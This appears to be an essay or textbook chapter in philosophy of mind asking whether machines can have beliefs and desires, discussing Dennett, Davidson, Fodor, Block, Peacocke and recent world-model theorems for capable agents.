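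A program may have no separate entry for an intention. Rao and Georgeff gave their system separate data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions because this made it easier to build and check, and easier for it to communicate with people. But they remark that a system which engineers *specify* in these terms need not contain such structures. If another robot had no list of plans in its memory, but kept to its decisions and arranged its other errands around them just as reliably, it would be odd to deny that it had intentions only because it lacked the list.

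## Can a system have beliefs and desires without representing them inside?

If a robot can have intentions without keeping a list of them, perhaps it can also have beliefs and desires without storing them. Interpretationists think so, because they hold that having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable as having them. Representationalists object that beliefs are supposed to explain behaviour, and that only a state inside the system could do that.

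### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. She could take what he calls the physical stance and use the laws of nature to trace the electricity through the computer's circuits. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables, so people mostly use the physical stance to explain breakdowns, such as when a computer doesn't answer because it isn't plugged in. She could instead take the design stance, following the program and assuming that every part does its job, just as a typist expects the bell to ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. But by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

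A chess player's best hope of predicting a computer opponent's moves is the intentional stance. She assumes that the computer has certain information about the board and certain goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and asks which move would be most rational given both. The prediction can go wrong if a part breaks, or if the program is badly designed and misses the best move. She can change stances whenever she likes, taking the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

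The computer uses its information to choose moves, so that information is much more like a belief than like something merely stored. Dennett illustrates the difference with a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In a sense the sheikh possesses the information in it, but he can't use it to decide anything.

The intentional stance also works for creatures that nobody designed. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without studying its brain or its training. But we have to assume that it is rational. If we didn't assume that the mouse believes what follows from its beliefs, we couldn't rule out its doing something stupid, and so we couldn't predict anything. When such a prediction fails, we usually suppose that the creature lacked some information or wanted something else, and doubt its rationality only as a last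 resort.

Dennett's 1971 definition required only that ascribing beliefs to the chess computer helps to explain and predict what it does. He didn't claim that the computer really has beliefs, and he thought the predictions would be the same whether one called them beliefs or "belief-analogues". According to Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, Dennett had gone further by 1979, holding that to believe something is just to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

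Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" argues that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, not convenient fictions. Suppose a row of a thousand squares alternates between black and white except for ten mistakes. We could list the colour of every square, but it is much shorter to say that the colours alternate and list the ten exceptions. The shorter description is possible because the row has a pattern, whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett thought that someone who couldn't see the patterns of belief and desire in behaviour would likewise be missing something real, even though those patterns have exceptions. He also accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns with different exceptions, and that there might be no further fact that makes one of them right.

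His best-known example, which Byrne traces to 1977, is about a chess program. The designer of a rival program complained that this one thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early". A program might, for example, score a position by counting the squares that its pieces attack. A queen attacks more squares than any other piece, so moves that free the queen would score well and the program would tend to bring it out early. If such a program really wants its queen out early, a system can have a desire without an inner representation of what it desires.

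### Davidson's radical interpreter

Davidson's version of interpretationism starts from language. He asked how someone could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary or any knowledge of the speaker's culture or psychology. He called this "radical interpretation". He wanted to find out what must be true of any creature that speaks and thinks, not to describe how we understand each other in everyday life.

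Suppose an interpreter who knows no German hears people say "Es regnet". Davidson assumes that she can tell from their behaviour when they hold a sentence true. As Ludwig explains, whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on what the speaker believes and what the sentence means. If the interpreter knew either, she could work out the other, but she starts out knowing neither.

The interpreter notices that people hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby and not otherwise. She can't yet infer what the sentence means, because they might be systematically wrong about the weather. So she assumes that their beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true. They then probably believe that it is raining, and "Es regnet" probably means that it is raining. She records rain nearby as a condition for the sentence to be true. She does the same for many other sentences, then looks for a theory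 of how the words contribute to these conditions and tests it on sentences she hasn't heard before.

The interpreter also has to make sense of each speaker as a whole. If her theory implies that a man putting up his umbrella believes the sky is clear and wants to get wet, she has probably mistranslated him. She should attribute a mistake to him when she can see why he might have made it, but if she attributes mistakes everywhere, she will have no reason to think he is speaking at all.

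Davidson called these assumptions the principle of charity, and later divided it into two. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely rational, and the principle of correspondence requires her to find his beliefs about his surroundings largely true. Ludwig points out that Davidson sometimes stated correspondence differently, as the assumption that speakers mostly agree with the interpreter or that most of the sentences they hold true are true. Neither version would help her get started, because neither lets her identify what any particular belief is about. She can use the rain to work out what the speaker believes only if she assumes his beliefs about his surroundings are usually right.

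Coherence is easier to defend than correspondence. If we imagine someone's beliefs, desires and movements fitting together less and less, we eventually stop thinking of them as an agent. But a person could apparently reason perfectly and still be wrong about everything around her, like the victim of Descartes's deceiving demon. Davidson replied that language is by nature a means of communication, so its meanings must be available to others. Ludwig thinks this shows at most that people with similar and mostly true beliefs could understand one another. Davidson needs the stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret any other in any circumstances.

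If the argument fails, we can still interpret other people, because we know that their bodies, surroundings and psychology are like ours. We know of far fewer similarities between ourselves and a machine. Its sensors may detect things that we can't, and it may have nothing like hunger or fear. We would therefore have to rely more on charity to interpret a robot than to interpret a neighbour.

Byrne argues that Dennett and Davidson share a bold claim:

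> Someone believes a thing if and only if an ideal, suitably informed interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to them.

Dennett and Davidson have different ideal interpreters in mind, however. Dennett's interpreter uses the methods we all use in everyday life, but never misapplies them or overlooks evidence, so it could attribute beliefs to a mouse or a chess computer. Davidson's interpreter builds a theory of an unfamiliar language from scratch, so it needs a speaker to interpret.

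The formula may look circular, since an interpreter who attributes beliefs must have beliefs too. Byrne accepts that it can't explain what belief is made of, and takes it to connect the facts about belief with our best judgements about them. He compares it with the idea that a thing is morally good if and only if an ideally impartial observer would judge it good. This can be true and informative even though "good" appears twice.

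### Why knowing the program is not enough

In his 1990 essay "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson asked what we could learn about a thinking machine by studying its program. He saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not think, decide and intend, provided it had many connected attitudes and had learned from the world. It would not matter that engineers had built it, or what they had built it from, as long as the material worked. But he argued that someone could understand the program completely and still not know what the machine was thinking, or whether it was thinking at all.

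A program specifies how a machine handles symbols according to their form, or syntax. Suppose the delivery robot's program contains the rule "if C7 is 1, add 10 to the cost of route A". Anyone who knows the rule can work out the numbers it will produce, but the rule does not connect C7 with a barrier or route A with a corridor. The engineer makes these connections when she decides what the symbols stand for. Davidson pointed out that what a symbol represents to a designer need not be what it represents to the device. He concluded that we can't learn the content of the device's states from the program alone, not that they have no content.

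He illustrated this with a drowsy man who is counting sheep when some goats get in among them. The man has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat", but he can number the animals, and the goats are animals 3, 9, 10 and 11. This list picks out the goats correctly, but he can't use it to express the discovery that goats have horns, because it doesn't cover the next goat to come along. In the same way, every thought a machine has may be an event in its circuits that an engineer could point to, even if engineering has no general term for the belief that it is raining.

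Adding the facts about how C7 is connected to the camera, and the camera to the corridor, would give us more than syntax, but Davidson thought we would still need the norms of rationality. If a woman believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, she ought not to believe that Tahiti is west of Honolulu. So if we are sure she has the first belief, we have good reason not to interpret her words as expressing the second. People do contradict themselves, but we identify beliefs partly by their logical relations to each other, and if too many of those relations fail, there are no beliefs left to identify. An interpreter therefore has to find a thinker largely reasonable. Describing a physical object, such as a black hole or a circuit, involves no such requirement.

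If Davidson is right, we can find out whether a machine has beliefs and desires only by trying to interpret what it does, as we would with a person. The program can still be evidence. If the robot's behaviour fits two interpretations equally well, it would be sensible to check whether C7 ever affects its route. Byrne notes that both Davidson and Dennett think an interpreter need not look inside the subject's head, but this does not follow from the argument about programs.

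### Fodor and the language of thought

Jerry Fodor, the main defender of representationalism, wanted to explain how a physical process can follow the rules of logic. A porter who believes that the mail room closes on Sundays learns that it is Sunday and concludes that the mail room is closed. Her two beliefs cause the conclusion, and they also give her good reason to accept it. Causes and reasons line up like this so often that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

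In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor proposed that thinking is computation over symbols in the head. Each symbol has a form and a meaning. With the right rules, a mechanism that responds only to the forms will move from true symbols to other true symbols. On this theory, someone who believes that the mail room is closed has a symbol with that meaning, and the symbol plays the role of a belief. Someone who wants the mail room to be closed has a symbol with the same meaning, but it plays the role of a desire. Philosophers sometimes say that the first symbol is in the "belief box" and the second is in the "desire box".

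Fodor later added, in a 1988 paper with Zenon Pylyshyn, that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think others. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. We should expect this if thoughts are built from reusable parts. An interpretationist can describe the same pattern, but it is less clear how she would explain it.

Fodor also answered the queen example in *Psychosemantics* (1987), where he denied that a thinker must represent everything about how she thinks. She must represent a thought that plays a causal role in her reasoning, but she can follow a rule without representing the rule. The program's tendency to bring its queen out is never an input to its calculations, so for Fodor it is not a counterexample. This seems right about how the program works, but the opponent's remark is still accurate about the program's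 behaviour and useful, and an interpretationist will ask what more is required for the program to have a desire.

If symbols have meanings, something must give them their meanings. Fodor looked to causal connections between a symbol and the things it is about, and other philosophers have developed theories with the same aim. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan examines one such theory, by Nicholas Shea, and argues that it yields a determinate content only with the help of practical considerations. Egan doesn't think this matters, because content is not strictly necessary for explanation in cognitive science. On a view like this, C7 might really be inside the robot and steer it, while "there is a barrier" is only a helpful label for what C7 does. That would be awkward for representationalists, who want the content to belong to the inner state whatever anyone finds it useful to say.

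### Does a thermostat want the room to be warm?

We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. If a system has beliefs whenever attributing them to it reliably predicts its behavior, thermostats seem to have beliefs, which looks like a good reason to reject this theory of belief.

Dennett replied in 1979 that the intentional stance has to help us predict more than we could without it. We could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we knew it wouldn't move already. With the thermostat we gain a little more, though hardly anything we couldn't get by describing a switch that closes when the temperature drops. If an engineer gave it more sensors and more ways to heat the building, or let it order its own fuel, the stance would become more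 useful and fewer interpretations would fit what it did. Dennett saw no sharp point at which such a machine would begin to have real beliefs. He also expected that any machine we could predict well this way would turn out to have inner states that we could treat as representations. He thought such states count as representations because of how they contribute to the machine's success, whereas Fodor thought the machine has beliefs because it has the representations.

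Another way to avoid attributing desires to thermostats is to say that a system can have a goal without wanting anything. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, describes the psychologist John Anderson's method of rational analysis. The researcher specifies a system's goal, models its environment, makes a few assumptions about its computing limits, and works out what behaviour would be best, which gives a prediction to test. A thermostat's goal is then to keep the temperature within a certain range, and the researcher doesn't have to suppose that it desires to. Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent works in much the same way. An interpretationist could use rational analysis for simple devices and reserve beliefs and desires for systems whose behaviour is too varied for it. Davidson would not need this option, because a thermostat has nothing close to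 the many connected attitudes he required.

### The machine that looks up every reply

A more serious challenge comes from a machine whose behaviour is as rich as anyone could require. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one of them always replies sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and typing speed is limited. To make the replies convincing, the programmers work out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

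When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for the whole hour, replying sensibly to everything. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. A two-way radio also passes on sensible replies that someone else thought of, but that person has to hear the questions. Block's programmers could have died years ago, so the machine itself has the capacity to reply.

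The example also works for a robot that moves rather than types. If the robot's camera can distinguish only a finite number of images, it can receive only finitely many sequences of images in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each sequence, and do the same for its other senses. The delivery robot that looks up its route in an engineer's table is a very small version of this.

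One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose the judge speaks twenty times in an hour and each time has 10,000 remarks to choose from. The number of possible conversations is

$$10{,}000^{20} = 10^{80},$$

which is about the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. So if we ever meet a machine that talks this well, we can be sure it isn't using such a list, and its conversation is good evidence of something more. But Block's point is about what intelligence *is*. If there is nothing more to having beliefs than behaving in the right way, even an impossibly large machine that behaved in that way would have them.

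Block rejects another reply, that every computer owes its intelligence to its programmers. If engineers made a machine intelligent by giving it general methods for learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own, just as our intelligence is ours and not our parents'. He compares his own machine, by contrast, with a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but once we know his method we stop giving him credit for the moves.

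An interpretationist could accept Block's verdict and let her ideal interpreter know how a system produces its behaviour. Byrne points out that nothing in the general idea of interpretation forbids this. The change would be small, because Block claims only that at least one kind of processing disqualifies a system from being intelligent, and he would still count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. But the interpretationist would have to give up the claim that what a system does and says is enough for it to have beliefs and desires.

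The machine doesn't show that representationalists are right either. It is full of stored sentences that mean something to the programmers, and "it is raining, so I'll take an umbrella" might appear among them thousands of times. But the machine only matches one string of sentences against another, so none of its states combines with others as a belief about rain would. Storing representations is therefore not enough for having beliefs, and representationalists have to say what the stored items must do.

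### Peacocke's marionette

Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example replaces the list of conversations with a human body. The body has no brain, and a computer on Mars controls it by radio. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite set of instructions about what a typical human would do for each possible past and present stimulus. The body therefore behaves just like a person. Peacocke held that it is only a Martian marionette and has no propositional attitudes.

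Byrne finds this verdict debatable, but argues that it would not refute interpretationism anyway. We can let the ideal interpreter know that the body is hollow and that a computer controls it. There would be a problem only if the verdict depended on the Martians' own thoughts. The interpreter would then have to discover whether the Martians were thinkers or were marionettes themselves, perhaps of creatures on Venus, who might be marionettes of creatures on Pluto, and so on.

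Byrne suggests shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the body's skull to show that the Martians don't matter. This ought to make no difference to whether the body has a mental life. If he is right, neither the Martians nor the computer's distance from the body is relevant. The example is then Block's machine with a body, since its computer stores a ready-made response for every history. People who think that it has no attitudes must therefore object to how the computer selects responses rather than where it is. A warehouse robot controlled by a computer in another building could have beliefs, as long as the computer did more than look up responses.

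### Coherence and rationality

Both of these examples count against judging by behaviour alone. But behaviour-based accounts automatically require some coherence, which representationalists can easily leave out. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, points out that we can't find a pattern of beliefs and desires in someone's behaviour unless the behaviour is somewhat coherent. If representations are real inner states, each with its own content, a system could have many of them that didn't fit together at all.

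Suppose the delivery robot represents two goals, taking a parcel to the mail room and charging its battery, and is excellent at finding routes. It gives the parcel priority and sets off, then gives the battery priority and turns round. It keeps switching, going backwards and forwards until its battery runs out, even though every move is the best way to achieve the goal that has priority at the time. An interpretationist would find it hard to say what this robot wanted, but a representationalist could point to two clear goals and a good planner, and might have to call the robot an agent.

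Shea therefore thinks that representationalists should add coherence, which comes in degrees, to their account of agency. People act incoherently too, but they have ways of keeping this under control. At a buffet, someone who wants both to eat a lot and to keep her friends' respect will usually weigh these goals in a fairly stable way. As a system gets better at pursuing many goals, it has more opportunities to undermine one while pursuing another, so it needs better ways to prevent this. Engineers can supply them through design or training. Shea doesn't use this to argue that interpretationism is true, and a representationalist can accept all of it. Bratman's norm of consistency requires something similar of a planner's intentions.

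Datteri raises a different question about rationality, concerning how people understand robots. Researchers often use questionnaires in which they show people pictures of a robot and ask them to choose between a mental and a mechanical description of it. People who choose the mental description are supposed to be taking Dennett's intentional stance. But as Datteri argues, the stance also involves assuming that the robot will act rationally on its beliefs and desires, which these questionnaires don't test. A pedestrian might think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her, but step back from the crossing because she doesn't trust it to act sensibly on this desire. She might also think that its desires affect its driving in some regular way that has nothing to do with rationality.

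We can't tell from this whether the car has desires, but it matters to Dennett's form of interpretationism if Byrne is right that Dennett's ideal interpreter follows our everyday methods. If we can use those methods to attribute attitudes without assuming much rationality, so can the ideal interpreter. Davidson could reply that the pedestrian must still take the car to be mostly sensible, or she would have no reason to think it wanted to avoid her rather than hit her. It is hard to know how sensible she must take it to be. Datteri notes that Dennett chose not to define rationality, so we often can't derive exact predictions from his theory.

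### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

Perhaps a system must represent the world to be good at many different tasks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied this in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", arguing that the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that seems to show he was wrong.

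In the theorem, an agent is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every goal and every history so far. A world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The theorem shows that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, someone can work out an accurate world model from its policy alone.

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet. Suppose that the delivery robot skids three times in ten when it crosses a wet patch, and that we don't know this. We ask the robot either to sound its horn and then skid *at most* *k* times in ten crossings, or to flash its lights and then skid *more than* *k* times. If *k* is 2, the chance of success is about 38% with the horn and 62% with the lights, so a robot that is good at achieving its goals will flash its lights. If *k* is 3, the horn is the better bet,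 with a chance of about 65%. So the robot switches from its lights to its horn when we raise *k* from 2 to 3, and from this switch alone we can infer that the chance of skidding is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With more crossings we could narrow this range.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to *n* steps. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is then at most

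$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07 when *n* is 101, and at most about 0.007 when *n* is 10,001. So an agent can't become good at very long tasks unless its policy contains very accurate information about the world.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents they had trained in a random environment with twenty states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Nayebi has since proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) that good average performance is enough, and that an agent which can't see everything must have a memory that works something like belief. But this holds only for distinctions that the agent's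 tasks test, so a robot whose errands never depend on the colour of the doors need not keep track of it.

This result supports the representationalist view but doesn't prove it. The information must be somewhere in the agent, because its inner workings produce its policy. But the theorem is about what an observer can work out from the policy, not about which inner states cause the agent's behaviour. It applies to every agent that performs well enough, however it is built, so even a gigantic table with the right action for every goal and history would "contain" a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows. Researchers come closer to the evidence that a representationalist needs when they look inside a neural network for such a model and change it to see whether the network then behaves as if the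 world were different.

An interpretationist can welcome the theorem too. The observer works out what the agent's policy implies about the world by assuming that the agent is competent, much as Davidson's interpreter works out what people believe by assuming that they are mostly rational and right. Richens and colleagues also show how to adapt the method to an agent with false beliefs. If we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the method recovers that model instead of the true one. But this assumes from the start that the agent has a model. The theorem also doesn't cover desires, because the experimenter supplies the goals.

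*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully observe their surroundings. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which shows how far this kind of world model can be from ordinary belief. Such an agent can place its bet, move about at random until it has made enough attempts, and achieve its goal without ever being able to tell that it has. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world at all. It would be strange to say that a porter had beliefs about where she was if she could reach the mail room but never find out that she had arrived.

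### Agents without attitudes

Interpretationists still think that many agents have beliefs and desires. Enactivists, who explain the mind by how a living thing interacts with its surroundings, sometimes claim instead that simple agents need no such attitudes. Salay (2021) contrasts the mainstream view, that to think is to use representations of things, with the view that to think is to behave in a way that is meaningfully directed towards some situation. A bacterium that swims towards sugar might be an agent in this sense without believing that there is sugar ahead.

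The enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that the whole idea of attributing content to inner processes is confused. In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh criticises some of their arguments and recommends that enactivists start from the weaker claim that psychologists don't have to attribute such content. The weaker claim is also easier to reconcile with the world-model theorem. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which pursues only immediate results can do so perfectly even if its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities in its environment. A robot that turned away from whatever its bumper touched could be such an agent. It might count as an agent in the enactivist's sense, but if it had no beliefs or desires, it could not act for a reason on either Hume's account or Bratman's.

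## Must a machine have many beliefs and desires to have one?

Davidson's holism of the mental is the view that a creature can have a belief or a desire only if it has many others connected with it. On this view, a robot that only turns away from whatever its bumper touches could not believe that something is in the way and have no other beliefs. Davidson used holism to explain why the computers of his day did not think and what a computer would need in order to think.

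### The chess computer

Davidson's main statement of this objection is in "Representation and Interpretation" (1990). People say that computers play chess, and Dennett had pointed out that we can predict a chess computer well by supposing that it wants to win. Davidson replied that such talk is metaphorical, and argued for this roughly as follows.

1. To play chess, a player has to move a piece as part of a game, and she has to do so intentionally.
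2. An intentional action needs a reason, which consists of a desired end and a belief that the action may achieve it.
3. A chess player's end is normally to win, so she must want to win, or at least understand what winning is.
4. Knowing what counts as a win at chess is not enough for this. She needs a general grasp of winning, and with it the idea of a rule, the idea that people do some things for their own sake, and the ability to recognise some activities as games.
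5. Wanting to win also takes other desires. Ordinary desires compete with a person's other values, change with experience and grow stale after repeated frustration.
6. A computer that is good only at chess has none of this. It therefore has no reason for its moves, and it plays chess only in a metaphorical sense.

A father playing chess with his daughter may see that she is close to tears and leave his queen where she can take it. He would normally like to win, but he cares more about her enjoying the game. A chess program on its easiest setting may also leave its queen undefended, but not because it cares about anything more than winning. The program may sacrifice a pawn to open a line of attack, but such trades are all means to checkmate, and it has no other goal that competes with that one.

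Step 4 is open to doubt. A child who had never played any game but chess might understand that she had won, and be delighted. Davidson could answer that she would have picked up most of the general idea from playing chess, since she must see that her opponent is trying to win too, that illegal moves don't count, and that nobody has lost if they have to stop at bedtime. This is plausible, but it leaves unclear how much of that idea she needs before she can want to win.

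In step 5, Davidson also moves rather quickly from asking whether wanting something requires "the possibility of having other desires" to concluding that it requires actually having many. A climber in the last hour of an ascent may seem to want only to reach the summit. Davidson's defenders can reply that she also wants to stay alive, even though she isn't thinking about it, which is why she would turn back in a storm. If so, her wish to reach the summit is a desire partly because another desire could outweigh it. A chess program has no other desire that could make it stop.

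### The flight from Turin

Davidson made a similar point about belief. In his example, we can learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8.30 on Tuesday mornings. Davidson held that the computer doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what flights are, where Turin is, or even that Tuesday is a day. He added that an engineer could easily put these facts into the computer's memory, and in principle any others it lacked.

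Adding the line "Tuesday is a day of the week" to a timetable program would not help much, because the computer would know as little about weeks as it did about Tuesdays. A traveller who knows when the flight leaves can combine this with many other things she knows. She won't set out for the airport at nine or expect anyone at the gate on Wednesday, and if she hears of a strike in Turin, she will wonder whether the plane will leave at all. The program contains the same departure time but draws none of these conclusions unless someone has programmed each one. For added facts to help, the program would have to combine them as she does.

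Davidson thought that a system must have much of the basic information people have before we can say that it knows facts or has ends. Until then, we can say only that it contains representations of facts, ends and strategies. This requirement doesn't rule out machines in general. Davidson found "no certain reason in principle" why an artefact, such as a computer, "could not think, hope, desire, intend, and act like a person". He allowed that there might be technical obstacles. Perhaps nothing the size of a brain could work as fast unless it were made of organic materials, or perhaps reasoning needs analogue devices, which work with continuous quantities instead of digits. He took these possibilities seriously but thought they had no philosophical interest.

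### What gives an attitude its content

Davidson thought the engineer couldn't stop after one line because we identify a belief partly by its relations to other beliefs. To believe that you are looking at a cat, you need the concept of a cat. Being able to tell cats from other things, as mice can, isn't enough. You must also understand what it would be to misapply the concept, by taking something for a cat that isn't one. That requires some beliefs about what cats are, for instance that they are animals, move around by themselves and have sensations. Davidson didn't think any particular belief of this kind was required, but someone who had none of them would have no beliefs about cats.

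Lepore and Ludwig (2004) explain in *Donald Davidson* that we can identify a belief or a desire only by seeing it as part of a system of attitudes with related contents, which interact in ways that show in behaviour. Davidson had come across this early in his career, when he and Merrill Carlsmith ran an experiment on choice. In each of several sessions, they asked people to choose between the options in every possible pair from a small set. The options were complicated enough that nobody could remember their earlier choices, and nobody received any payoff until the end. At first, some people chose one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. These circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent.

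Davidson and Carlsmith then added up each person's choices across all the sessions, and took her to prefer whichever option in a pair she had chosen more often. By this count, there were almost no circles. Davidson concluded that we can make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes. We treat an occasional circular choice as a slip because the person's other choices fit together. If her choices went in circles however often we asked, we could not say which option she preferred.

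### An artificial man

In "The Material Mind" (1973) Davidson imagined an artefact that seems to meet all these demands. Suppose that scientists come to understand the human brain completely and build a man, whom Davidson called Art, out of a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials. Art is physically just like a man, inside and out, and nobody could discover that he was artificial by watching, prodding or talking to him. Davidson thought we would have no less reason to call Art a voluntary agent than to call anyone else one. We would change our minds if we found a radio receiver inside him and learned that someone else was controlling him with it.

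Art's makers can predict all his movements from physics, but Davidson argued that this would not tell them what Art thinks. He later argued the same about knowing a computer's program. Suppose Art's makers know exactly which sights and sounds will make him say "That's a whale". Whether he would take this back if he learned that the animal was not a mammal depends on what he means by "mammal", and to find that out they would need to know how he uses other words. A person who says "That's a shooting star" may believe that some stars are small and cold, or may just use the phrase for meteors. We usually decide which by considering what else the person says, and Art's makers would have to do the same.

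If Art has any attitudes, he has many connected ones, because his makers copied a creature that has them. The example suggests that being manufactured does not prevent something from thinking. Davidson later held that a thinker also needs a history of interacting with the world, which a newly built Art would lack.

### Does belief require language?

Art can talk, and Davidson came to think that talking was essential to thought. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson (1975) argued that a creature can't have thoughts unless it can interpret the speech of others, and he defended the claim again in "Rational Animals". If he was right, dogs and young infants have no beliefs or desires.

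The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog barks up the oak, and we naturally say he thinks the cat went up it. Davidson asked what the dog was supposed to think. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and may be the one the cat climbed last time. A person could believe that the cat was in the oak without believing that it was in the oldest tree, but it is hard to know what would show that a dog believed one and not the other. We could say only that the dog has a belief about that tree, however he thinks of it. Davidson replied that the dog must still think of it in some way, and that to think of it *as a tree* he would need general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn.

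Davidson admitted that this shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language. His main argument is about surprise. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and then find the pocket empty, you are surprised. A loud noise might startle you even if you had no beliefs, but Davidson thought that to be surprised you have to notice that what you believed was false. That is a belief about a belief, so you need the concept of belief. He thought that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises. He also thought that having the concept of belief involves having the idea of an objective truth that beliefs can fail to match, and that we get this idea only by communicating with others about a world we share. He admitted that he did not know how to prove the last step.

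An earlier step is doubtful too. A dog that finds its bowl empty might stop expecting food there without considering that it had been wrong. Davidson would say that the dog had learned something useful but did not grasp the difference between what it believed and what was true. It is not obvious why a creature must grasp this difference to have beliefs that are true or false.

Donald Weiss tried to describe a creature that grasps the concept of belief without language. Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet, hatches alone on Earth and has never met anyone. He heats a piece of unfamiliar metal but can't hammer it into shape. He tries again, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson called Weiss's description question-begging, but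 agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had reflective thoughts. This seems to concede a good deal, because it is hard to explain those fifteen minutes without supposing that Arthur was thinking about what had gone wrong.

Small children raise another difficulty. In a standard psychological test, children hear a story in which a boy puts some chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it while he is out. Most three-year-olds say that the boy will look in the new place, while most five-year-olds say he will look in the cupboard. Many psychologists have concluded that three-year-olds don't yet understand that beliefs can be false. But three-year-olds surely have beliefs about where chocolate is. Some experiments that measure where infants look suggest that they understand false beliefs before they can talk, though psychologists dispute these results. If the experiments are right, the concept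 of belief does not require language. If they are wrong and three-year-olds don't understand false beliefs, having beliefs does not require the concept of belief. Davidson could say that three-year-olds partly grasp the concept, since they understand being told that they are wrong. But if a partial grasp is enough, he would need some further reason to deny that Arthur or a chimpanzee has one.

Davidson thought it acceptable to explain what animals do by their beliefs and desires. We can explain a missile's path better by what its designers wanted, but we often have no better way to explain a dog's behaviour. He thought, however, that we then attribute far more to the dog than its behaviour calls for. His example was monkeys that make different warning sounds for snakes, eagles and lions. The other monkeys respond suitably, by climbing, running or hiding, but in his view none of them believes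 that a lion is coming. He added that this was no reason to be less kind to animals.

Roskies rejects Davidson's arguments in *Davidson on Believers*, citing work on child development and animal behaviour, and points out that Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who stayed silent. That person could talk if she chose, but an interpreter who can work out what she believes by watching her has the same kind of evidence about an ape. The philosopher Diana Couto reads Davidson more charitably, arguing that he never meant to deny all thought to creatures without language. This would make his view easier to accept, but he did write that dogs have no beliefs or other propositional attitudes, so any thoughts he allowed them would have to be of some other kind.

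### A threshold or a matter of degree?

In "Rational Animals", Davidson said there is a dramatic difference between having some propositional attitudes and having none, though he allowed for borderline cases. In "Turing's Test" (1990), he suggested treating thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as we do with a developing child. He later explained that the middle of the range is so hard to describe because we have one vocabulary for mindless things and another for thoughts, but none for what lies between them.

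Treating thought as a matter of degree fits with Davidson's claim that no particular belief is required. Suppose a woman with an ordinary knowledge of trees gradually forgets it all, first that they burn, then that they need water, then that they have leaves. In the end she has no beliefs about trees, but it would be odd to pick out one fact whose loss made the difference. The content of a belief also can't depend on every other belief a person has. If it did, learning something new about Turin would change the content of all her other beliefs, and no two people could agree about anything.

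A person's attitudes need not form a single tight system either. To explain how people can be irrational, Davidson suggested that the mind is weakly partitioned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he thought that attitudes could lie in different "territories" and so avoid direct conflict. For example, a woman might think like an accountant at work and believe in lucky numbers at the races. Perhaps, then, a machine could have just one small territory. A chess program has many connected states, and when one registers that a bishop is attacking a knight, others change accordingly. If belief requires connections, the program has plenty, and we could say that it has beliefs only about chess.

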